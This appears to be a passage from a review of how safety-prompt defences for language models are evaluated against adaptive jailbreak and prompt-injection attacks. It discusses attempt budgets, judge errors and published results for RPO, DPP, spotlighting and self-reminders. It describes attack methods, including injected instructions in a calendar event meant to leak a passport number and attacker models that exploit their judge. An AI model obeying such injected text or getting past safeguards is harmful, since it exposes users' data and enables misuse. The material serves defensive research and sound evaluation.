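A threat model is a description of the attacker that a defence is meant to stop, covering their goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, Carlini and colleagues note, it's often impossible to say what result would contradict the developer's claim. For a safety prompt, a usable threat model has to settle at least these points:

| Point | Possible answers |
|---|---|
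| What the attacker knows | Nothing about the defence; that a safety prompt exists; its exact text; the model's weights |
| What the attacker sees | Replies only; the probabilities of tokens; gradients |
| How many attempts | Prompts per request, messages per conversation, and computing time |
| When the attack stops | At the first success, or after a fixed number of attempts |
| Who judges | A person, a rule or a model, and whether the attacker can use the same judge |

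Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists. They allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A written safety prompt is easy to replace, but a user may be able to get the model to repeat it, so it's safer to assume that the attacker has read it. A random delimiter that the software generates for each conversation would be a better secret.

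Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can delete the safety prompt, so they don't need to attack it. Access to the weights matters when a company runs the same model as a service with its own safety prompt. An attacker can then practise on a private copy as often as they like and send the company only the finished attack. Limiting attempts through the company's website wouldn't prevent this.

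A paper's tests don't always match its stated threat model. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) describe an attacker who can observe the model's outputs and "iterate across multiple queries", but they ran each prompt once in their experiments.

The number of attempts can matter more than the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 attempts at each, and GCG succeeded on 31% with one attempt at each. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated plain harmful requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times with very random sampling, and 83% of the requests eventually succeeded. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on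 the same model, though with a different judge.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on the Vicuna model reversed when they changed how many attempts each attack could make. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 attempts, while one that uses a fictional scenario succeeded 32% of the time with one attempt. When both had up to five attempts, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time and the fictional scenario 66%. The rewriting attack also had only one starting point in the second comparison, down from five, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole change. Attacks with the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of computation, since some use extra models or compute gradients between attempts.

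The stopping rule can bias the result in either direction. If an attack stops as soon as its own lenient judge accepts an answer, and a stricter judge then rejects that answer, the attack counts as a failure even though it might have succeeded with more attempts. If the attack keeps going, the final judge has more chances to wrongly flag a safe answer. With 90 independent attempts at each request, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would count about 60% of requests as broken even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

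### When the judge is wrong

Niloy and Rahaman's study shows how much a judge can distort a result. They sent 250 jailbreak prompts to each of seven open-weight models and scored the answers in two ways. Their rule-based judge counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list of refusals or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a successful attack otherwise. Their content judge was a language model that checked the start of each answer for harmful content.

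On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 40.8% with the rule and 18.4% with the content judge. Much of the difference arose because the rule's list of refusals used straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals that the model wrote with curly ones. At least 49 of the 102 attacks that the rule counted as successful had produced such refusals. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to about 21%. The mistake also made Llama-3.1-8B look far less safe than the older Llama-3-8B, although the two scored almost the same with the content judge.

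Fixing the apostrophes wouldn't make the rule reliable. On Mistral-7B it gave a success rate of 39.6%, against 62.0% from the content judge, perhaps because some answers included both a refusal phrase and harmful material. The content judge isn't a secure reference either, because Niloy and Rahaman hadn't yet validated it against human labels. It also counted partly harmful answers as successes, and rated only 0.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers as fully harmful.

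In the same study, adding the self-reminder cut Mistral-7B's attack success rate from 50% to 10%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 45% to 5%. Niloy and Rahaman used just 20 prompts per model, so successes fell from ten to two and from nine to one. Drops this large probably aren't chance, but they could be partly an artefact, because the researchers scored this experiment only with the faulty rule, and a safety prompt can change how a model words its refusals. If the reminder led Llama to use more phrases from the list, its score would improve without any change in what it refused. The researchers didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, and they call the result provisional.

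Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for this kind of error. If *α* is the true attack success rate with one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A model with a safety prompt and the same model without it could differ in this way, so researchers need to check the judge on answers from both.

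Judges that only look for refusals can count useless answers as successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by a phrase list, but 2.7% when judged by a language model that scored the content. They read 50 of Vicuna's answers, and 31 of them just translated the request back into English.

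*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to deal with such answers by filtering them before they are judged. The system splits an answer into short pieces and selects those that bear on the original request. It then checks the selection for relevance and unnecessary material, and revises the selection until it stops improving. A final judge sees only the selected pieces and the request. An attack counts as successful if the model understood the request and answered it completely.

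JailMeter correctly judged 97.27% of 330 answers that people had labelled, after obvious refusals were removed. The eight other judges tested scored between 29% and 81%. Only about 22% of the answers were real successes, so a judge could score 78% by labelling every answer a failure, as one of the eight did. More impressively, JailMeter found about 95% of the successes, and about 93% of the answers it flagged as successes were real successes.

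HarmBench's purpose-trained classifier, which Zhou and colleagues used to test RPO, did much worse here. Nearly half of the answers it flagged as successful attacks were failures by Huang and colleagues' standard, partly because HarmBench counts a clear but incompetent attempt to help as a success. Huang and colleagues also designed both their own judge and the standard used to assess it, and all 330 answers came from one model, GPT-4o-mini.

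JailMeter may be less dependable in an adaptive test. Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker could target the judge instead of the model. An automated attacker can do this by accident if it gets its reward from a judge and learns to produce answers that the judge misclassifies. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

### Testing an attacker on new behaviours

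An attacker that trains against a defence can overfit, just as a defence can. It may find a trick that works for one harmful request but no others. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) designed a test that distinguishes such tricks from attacks that also work on other requests. Their defences change the model's weights, but the same test would work for a safety prompt.

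For each defended model, a separate language model was trained to attack it on 15 harmful behaviours, then tested on 85 new ones. The attacker had 40 attempts at each behaviour, in eight sessions of five, and could revise its prompt within a session after reading the reply. The defence counted as broken for a behaviour if any of the 40 replies scored above a fixed threshold on the StrongREJECT scale.

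The score on the 85 new behaviours measures whether the attacker has found a general weakness, while the score on the 15 it practised on is closer to the threat from someone who keeps working towards one specific goal. Against one defended version of Phi-4-reasoning, the attacker succeeded on 67% of the practised behaviours and 6% of the new ones. With only 15 practised behaviours, the 67% is imprecise, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (42% to 85%) is far above 6%. Reporting only the score on new behaviours would make this defence look much safer than it is against an attacker with a fixed goal.

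Shah and colleagues also report that fixed jailbreak prompts succeeded against undefended GPT-OSS-20B only 12% of the time, while the trained attacker succeeded on 94% of behaviours. The static score alone could make a defence seem almost unnecessary. However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of adapting, because the trained attacker's score counts the best of 40 attempts. Giving the fixed prompts 40 attempts too would show how much of the gap this explains. The judge used to train the attackers also scored them, so some of their recorded successes may come from exploiting its errors.

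### A checklist for reading a paper

Many papers now say that their defence resists adaptive attacks, but an "adaptive attack" can mean anything from a week of expert effort to one run of PAIR. These questions help to distinguish strong tests from weak ones. Carlini and colleagues caution against following their own, longer checklist mechanically, because a useless defence can pass every item.

- **What did the researchers change about the attack after studying the defence?** If they only name a known attack, the test was probably generic.
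- **Did the attacker have the text of the safety prompt?** If not, the result may depend on keeping the prompt secret.
- **Did the attack run against the defended model?** Prompts made for an undefended model and then replayed are a static test.
- **Does the paper give success rates for several budgets?** If success is still rising at the largest budget, the final figure mostly reflects when the researchers stopped.
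- **How well does the same attack do without the defence?** An attack that fails on the undefended model can't show that the defence works. Plain requests, repeated equally often, are a useful second comparison.
- **Does the adaptive attack beat the fixed ones?** An attacker who knows more should do at least as well on nearly every request. If they don't, the attack probably has a fault.
- **Who checked the judge?** People should have labelled a sample of answers from the model with and without the defence, and the final judge should ideally be different from the one that guided the attack.
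- **Did any people try to break it?** They should have known how the defence works and had time to experiment.
- **How many requests and runs are behind the figure?** No successes in 20 requests is compatible with a true rate of about 14% (at 95% confidence).
- **How many harmless requests did the same prompt refuse?** The researchers should measure this with the exact prompt and settings that faced the attacker.

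## What happens when the attacker adapts

Two of the teams that built optimised prompts also tested them against attacks that could adapt to them. Zhou and colleagues let GCG and PAIR build their attack prompts with RPO's suffix already in place. On JailbreakBench, PAIR then succeeded against Vicuna on 20% of requests, compared with 16% in the non-adaptive test and 82% with no defence. Neither attack succeeded against Llama-2, but this is weak evidence for the suffix because PAIR had succeeded on only 4% of requests without it, and GCG on 2%.

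Xiong and colleagues tried more kinds of attack on DPP and competing defences. GCG, AutoDAN and the attack that uses examples of compliance were given the exact text of the defence. PAIR and TAP ran against the defended model and used its replies to adjust their prompts. Another attack repeated the plain request under many different sampling settings, which users of an ordinary chat product usually can't change. On average, the adaptive attacks succeeded against DPP on 15.9% of requests with Llama-2 and 46.9% with Mistral's model, compared with 3.8% and 2.0% in the fixed test.

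Those averages mix different sets of attacks. Counting only the attacks that appear in both tests, which leaves three for Llama-2 and five for Mistral, gives a fairer comparison:

| Defence | Llama-2, fixed | Llama-2, adaptive | Mistral, fixed | Mistral, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's default prompt | Not tested | Not tested | 48% | 97% |
| Self-reminder | 11% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
| Goal prioritisation | 19% | 46% | 26% | 73% |
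| RPO | 30% | 48% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DPP | 5% | 13% | 2% | 51% |

DPP still did best in every column, but on Mistral's model it went from almost never failing to failing half the time overall. PAIR's success rate against it rose from 4% to 84%, and TAP's from 2% to 84%. On Llama-2, the size of DPP's lead depended on the search run. Across the four adaptive attacks, the average success rate was 15.9%, 16.8% and 23.9% in three runs, compared with 24.1% for the self-reminder, which needs no optimisation.

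The strangest result is for RPO, which GCG beat on 92% of requests with Llama-2 in Xiong and colleagues' test, while Zhou and colleagues reported 0%. Both teams ran GCG for 500 steps with RPO's suffix in place, so the length of the search doesn't explain the difference. Even without a defence, GCG worked much better for Xiong and colleagues (55%, against 2% for Zhou and colleagues), and the two teams used different requests and judges.

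Another odd result is that GCG did better with RPO's suffix in place than with no defence. The gibberish suffix may have made Llama-2 easier to attack. Or it may have led to broken answers that contained no refusal phrase, which would count as successful attacks under Xiong and colleagues' phrase list. Someone would have to read the answers to find out.

### Attackers with a large budget

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO on HarmBench with two methods and succeeded on 96% and 98% of requests. In the more successful method, the attacker was a language model without safety training. It received the methods section of the RPO paper and made at least 160 attempts at each request, and the researchers trained it further on the results. The researchers didn't report how the same attacks did without RPO's suffix, so the result shows that a strong attacker can break RPO but not how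 much RPO slowed it down.

They also tested two prompts meant to stop prompt injection. One was spotlighting, and the other was "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues report adaptive success above 95% against both. Their detailed results, with up to 800 queries per scenario, vary more between models than that summary suggests:

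| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 47% | 69% |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that such prompts "offer no robustness improvement beyond the undefended model". Their data support this for Gemini and Llama, but not for spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. They expect that an attacker who ran several searches in parallel would do well against GPT-5 Mini too. Their comparison of the automated search with human competitors gives this some support. In 29 scenarios where they could compare the two, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

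### One attempt and ten attempts

Few developers face an attacker who trains a language model against their system prompt. Bayoumi and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with up to ten attempts per behaviour. They ran it on the same 300 HarmBench behaviours with and without each defence. The model had no information about which defence was in use. After each failure, it received the first 500 characters of the reply, and it had access to its last six attempts.

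The layered defence in the last row of their results combines spotlighting, a self-reminder and a check on the model's answer.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, one attempt | Qwen2.5-7B, up to ten | Llama-3.1-8B, one attempt | Llama-3.1-8B, up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
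| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The single attempts used HarmBench's fixed prompts, whereas the attacker wrote its own. In all eight set-ups, the success rate of the attacker's first attempt was within 7 percentage points of the rate for the fixed prompts, so this difference matters less than it might. The ten-attempt rates may be slightly too high, because the judge had up to ten chances to wrongly flag a safe answer as harmful.

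The defensive prompts still worked when the attacker had ten attempts instead of one. On Qwen, the self-reminder lowered attack success by 10.7 points against one attempt and by 14.0 points against ten, though its benefit as a share of the undefended rate shrank from 31% to 19%. On Llama that share hardly shrank, and the reminder prevented about two thirds of successes in both cases. Bayoumi and colleagues write that on Qwen the fixed test suggests roughly three times more protection than the defences provide. That fairly describes how far the attack success rates rose, but the rate for the undefended model rose even more.

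Spotlighting did much worse on Llama. The fixed test showed no clear difference between spotlighting (7.0%) and the reminder (8.0%), and a developer who chose by those figures might have picked spotlighting. With ten attempts, the attacker beat spotlighting almost twice as often as it beat the reminder.

Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating a message as data, while a plain statement of safety obligations gives the attacker less to argue against. If so, the attacker should also have done worse against the plain statement on Qwen, but it did about equally well against both prompts.

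The position of the defence text may also matter. The reminder comes after the user's message, and spotlighting's main instruction comes before it. Xiong and colleagues compared versions of DPP in the two positions on Llama-2. Against fixed GCG prompts, the average attack success rate was 13% with the patch before the message and 6% with it after. Against adaptive GCG, the rates were 57% and 15%. But RPO's suffix also comes after the message, and RPO still failed against adaptive attacks.

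The simplest explanation is that the reminder made Llama refuse more requests of all kinds. The reminder also caused many more false refusals than spotlighting on Llama, while on Qwen the two prompts were close on both measures. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another.

### More attempts or better attempts

An attacker with ten attempts can succeed by learning from the replies or by luck. To separate the two, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 of the behaviours with Qwen's replies hidden, so the attacker knew only that each attempt had failed.

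| Set-up on Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed prompt | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Layered defence | 11 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

Most of the rise in successful attacks came from repeated attempts. Letting the attacker read the model's replies added two successes in one case and seven in the other, and neither difference is statistically significant. Bayoumi and colleagues infer that making refusals less informative wouldn't help much.

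This probably doesn't hold for stronger attackers. A 7-billion-parameter model may just be bad at figuring out why a prompt failed. Nasr and colleagues found that their trained attacker did poorly at first but improved dramatically after a few rounds, so it was clearly learning. The control also excluded Llama and didn't test the self-reminder or spotlighting on their own.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

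If every attempt against spotlighting on Qwen had the same independent 20.3% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on

$$1 - (1 - 0.203)^{10} \approx 0.90$$

or about 90% of behaviours. The measured rate was 56.7%. The same formula overshoots for every defence in the table, by the most for the undefended Llama model, where it gives 91% against a measured 47.7%.

The formula fails because some requests are much harder than others. An average success rate of 20.3% can come from a few requests that nearly always work and many that almost never do. Extra attempts then add little, because the easy requests have usually succeeded already and the hard ones will probably fail again. Attempts by the same attacker also tend to resemble one another, which makes a new attempt even less likely to succeed where earlier ones failed.

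Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, put this into a formula. They assume that each request has its own chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The success rate after *N* attempts is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\ \beta + N)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}$$

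where *B* is the beta function, and *α* and *β* set the shape of the curve. For large *N*, the share of requests that survive shrinks in proportion to *N* to the power −*α*. A small *α* means that many requests are very hard, so success rises slowly.

Setting *α* to about 0.37 and *β* to about 1.46 reproduces both of the measured rates for spotlighting on Qwen. So does a cruder assumption, that 43% of the behaviours can never succeed and each attempt at the others has a 35% chance. The two assumptions disagree about what would happen next:

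| Assumption about the requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 20% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Chances follow a Beta distribution | 20% | 57% | 81% |
| 43% never succeed, the rest are equally hard | 20% | 57% | 57% |

The last column is a calculation, and Bayoumi and colleagues' data can't show which row is closest to the truth. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) offers some evidence for a mixture from another experiment. For some behaviours, nearly every attempt succeeded, while for a large share, no attempt in 100 did. A Beta distribution alone couldn't describe this, so the paper's model adds a group of requests with no chance of success. Even so, a different attack might succeed on its first attempt at a request that this attacker failed on 100 times.

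The safest way to estimate the risk from a large number of attempts is to try each request many times and record how often it succeeds. With 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. A developer who tests only the attack that looks strongest on one attempt may therefore miss one that is more dangerous over repeated attempts.

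### Adding a check on the answer

In the layered defence, the model rereads its answer in a new context, with an instruction to look for harm. If it finds any, the user gets a refusal. The attacker's message isn't in that context, so it can't directly influence the review. However, an attacker can still ask for the answer in a form that the model fails to recognise as harmful when it rereads it.

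This defence had the lowest attack success rate on both models. On Qwen, most of its advantage over spotlighting alone came from the check. Bayoumi and colleagues had saved the answers the check blocked, so they could calculate the success rate without it. In the fixed test, the two input defences together let through 18.3% of attacks, only two percentage points less than spotlighting alone. Adding the check cut this to 9.7%. On Llama, the rate was already lower, and it fell from 6.0% to 4.0%.

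The researchers think a second input layer adds little because both layers fail in the same way. Each relies on the model obeying an instruction about how to handle the message, and an attack that overcomes one instruction often overcomes the other. They report that on Qwen, the adaptive attacker beat the self-reminder on 73% of the behaviours where it also beat spotlighting. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 60%, because the attacker beat the reminder on 60% of all behaviours. However, about a quarter of the outcomes changed when the researchers reran the attack with a new random seed, so even two identical defences wouldn't have overlapped completely. Overall, the evidence suggests that the two layers share some of their weakness, but not all of it.

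The check's effectiveness depends on the model that performs it. With ten attempts, the attacker still beat the layered defence on 45.0% of behaviours on Qwen and 11.7% on Llama. On Llama, the layered defence's 4.7-point advantage over the self-reminder alone could be due to chance. The layered defence also refused 19.6% of XSTest's safe requests on Qwen and 25.6% on Llama, but the check caused only 16 of the 49 refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. A developer might do better by combining the check with a lighter input prompt, which Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test.

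In an earlier design, Bayoumi and colleagues tried to avoid false refusals by using a classifier to decide when to apply the input defence. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful behaviours as safe, so the model received them with no protection. These 116 made up 39% of the behaviours but 73% of the successful attacks. Such a defence can't help with requests the classifier misses, and those are probably the same well-disguised requests that are hard for the model to recognise. The team removed the classifier and accepted the extra false refusals.

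### No security, or a higher price

Nasr et al. and Bayoumi et al. draw different lessons from results that don't really conflict, because they judge defences by different standards. Nasr et al. wouldn't call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could beat it in a day, and the prompts they tested fail that test. Bayoumi et al. set out "to raise the cost of an attack rather than to prevent it outright", which their prompts partly achieve.

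On Qwen without a defence, the attacker succeeded on 74.3% of behaviours with ten attempts. Under the Beta model, reaching that rate against spotlighting would take very roughly 44 attempts. If some requests can never succeed, as in the cruder model, no number of attempts would be enough. Needing about four times as many attempts matters if the service notices repeated harmful requests or suspends accounts that make them, but much less if the attacker is running the model on their own computer. Bayoumi and colleagues' attack took about four minutes per behaviour on one consumer graphics card, so even four times as many attempts would probably take less than an hour.

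Against a stronger attacker, a defence can add almost no extra work. Nasr and colleagues recorded how many queries their search needed before its first success. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 with no defence and 14 with either spotlighting or prompt sandwiching. For this model and attacker, that is strong evidence against the view that defences make attacks take more effort. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting raised the median from 58 to 73.5 and prompt sandwiching lowered it to 38. These medians exclude scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the benefit of spotlighting, which stopped many more attacks altogether.

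The strongest evidence for prompt defences under adaptive attack comes from *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google report. In one test, an attacker hid instructions in a calendar event to make Gemini leak the user's passport number. A version of TAP succeeded every time against Gemini 2.0 with no defence. When the researchers ended the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information, an adaptive version succeeded 10.8% of the time. Against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on such attacks, the attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. The report argues that combining training with other defences forces attackers to use methods that cost more or are easier to detect.

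That warning prohibits one specific act, though, and it would also hinder a user who wanted to share the information. A safety prompt against jailbreaks has to cover every kind of harm, even when the model may not recognise the harm. The 10.8% may also be too low, because adapting the attack made it *less* successful in 8 of the report's 24 combinations of attack and defence. This suggests that the search sometimes got stuck and missed attacks that would have worked.

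Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to the attacker's strength and budget. Even when those are fixed, it is unclear whether the model would always refuse the requests it still refuses or is only unlikely to answer them on any one attempt. Nguyen and colleagues take the second view. They describe Llama 2's safeguards as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion" because the model eventually gave harmful answers to many plain requests that it had refused at first. If they are right, a safety prompt lowers the chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, but a patient attacker can get one by repeating the request. The prompt would still protect against people who give up after one or two refusals.

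The newest commercial models in these tests date from 2025, and they were tested against prompt injection, not jailbreaks. Current models may obey system prompts more reliably, but attackers can use stronger models too, so the old rates could be too high or too low. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is more recent but doesn't resolve this uncertainty. It compares each harmful prompt with altered versions of it, but sends every prompt in a separate conversation and excludes attackers who adapt over several turns. It also treats the system prompt as hidden, so readers can't tell from a low score how much of the protection came from a safety prompt.
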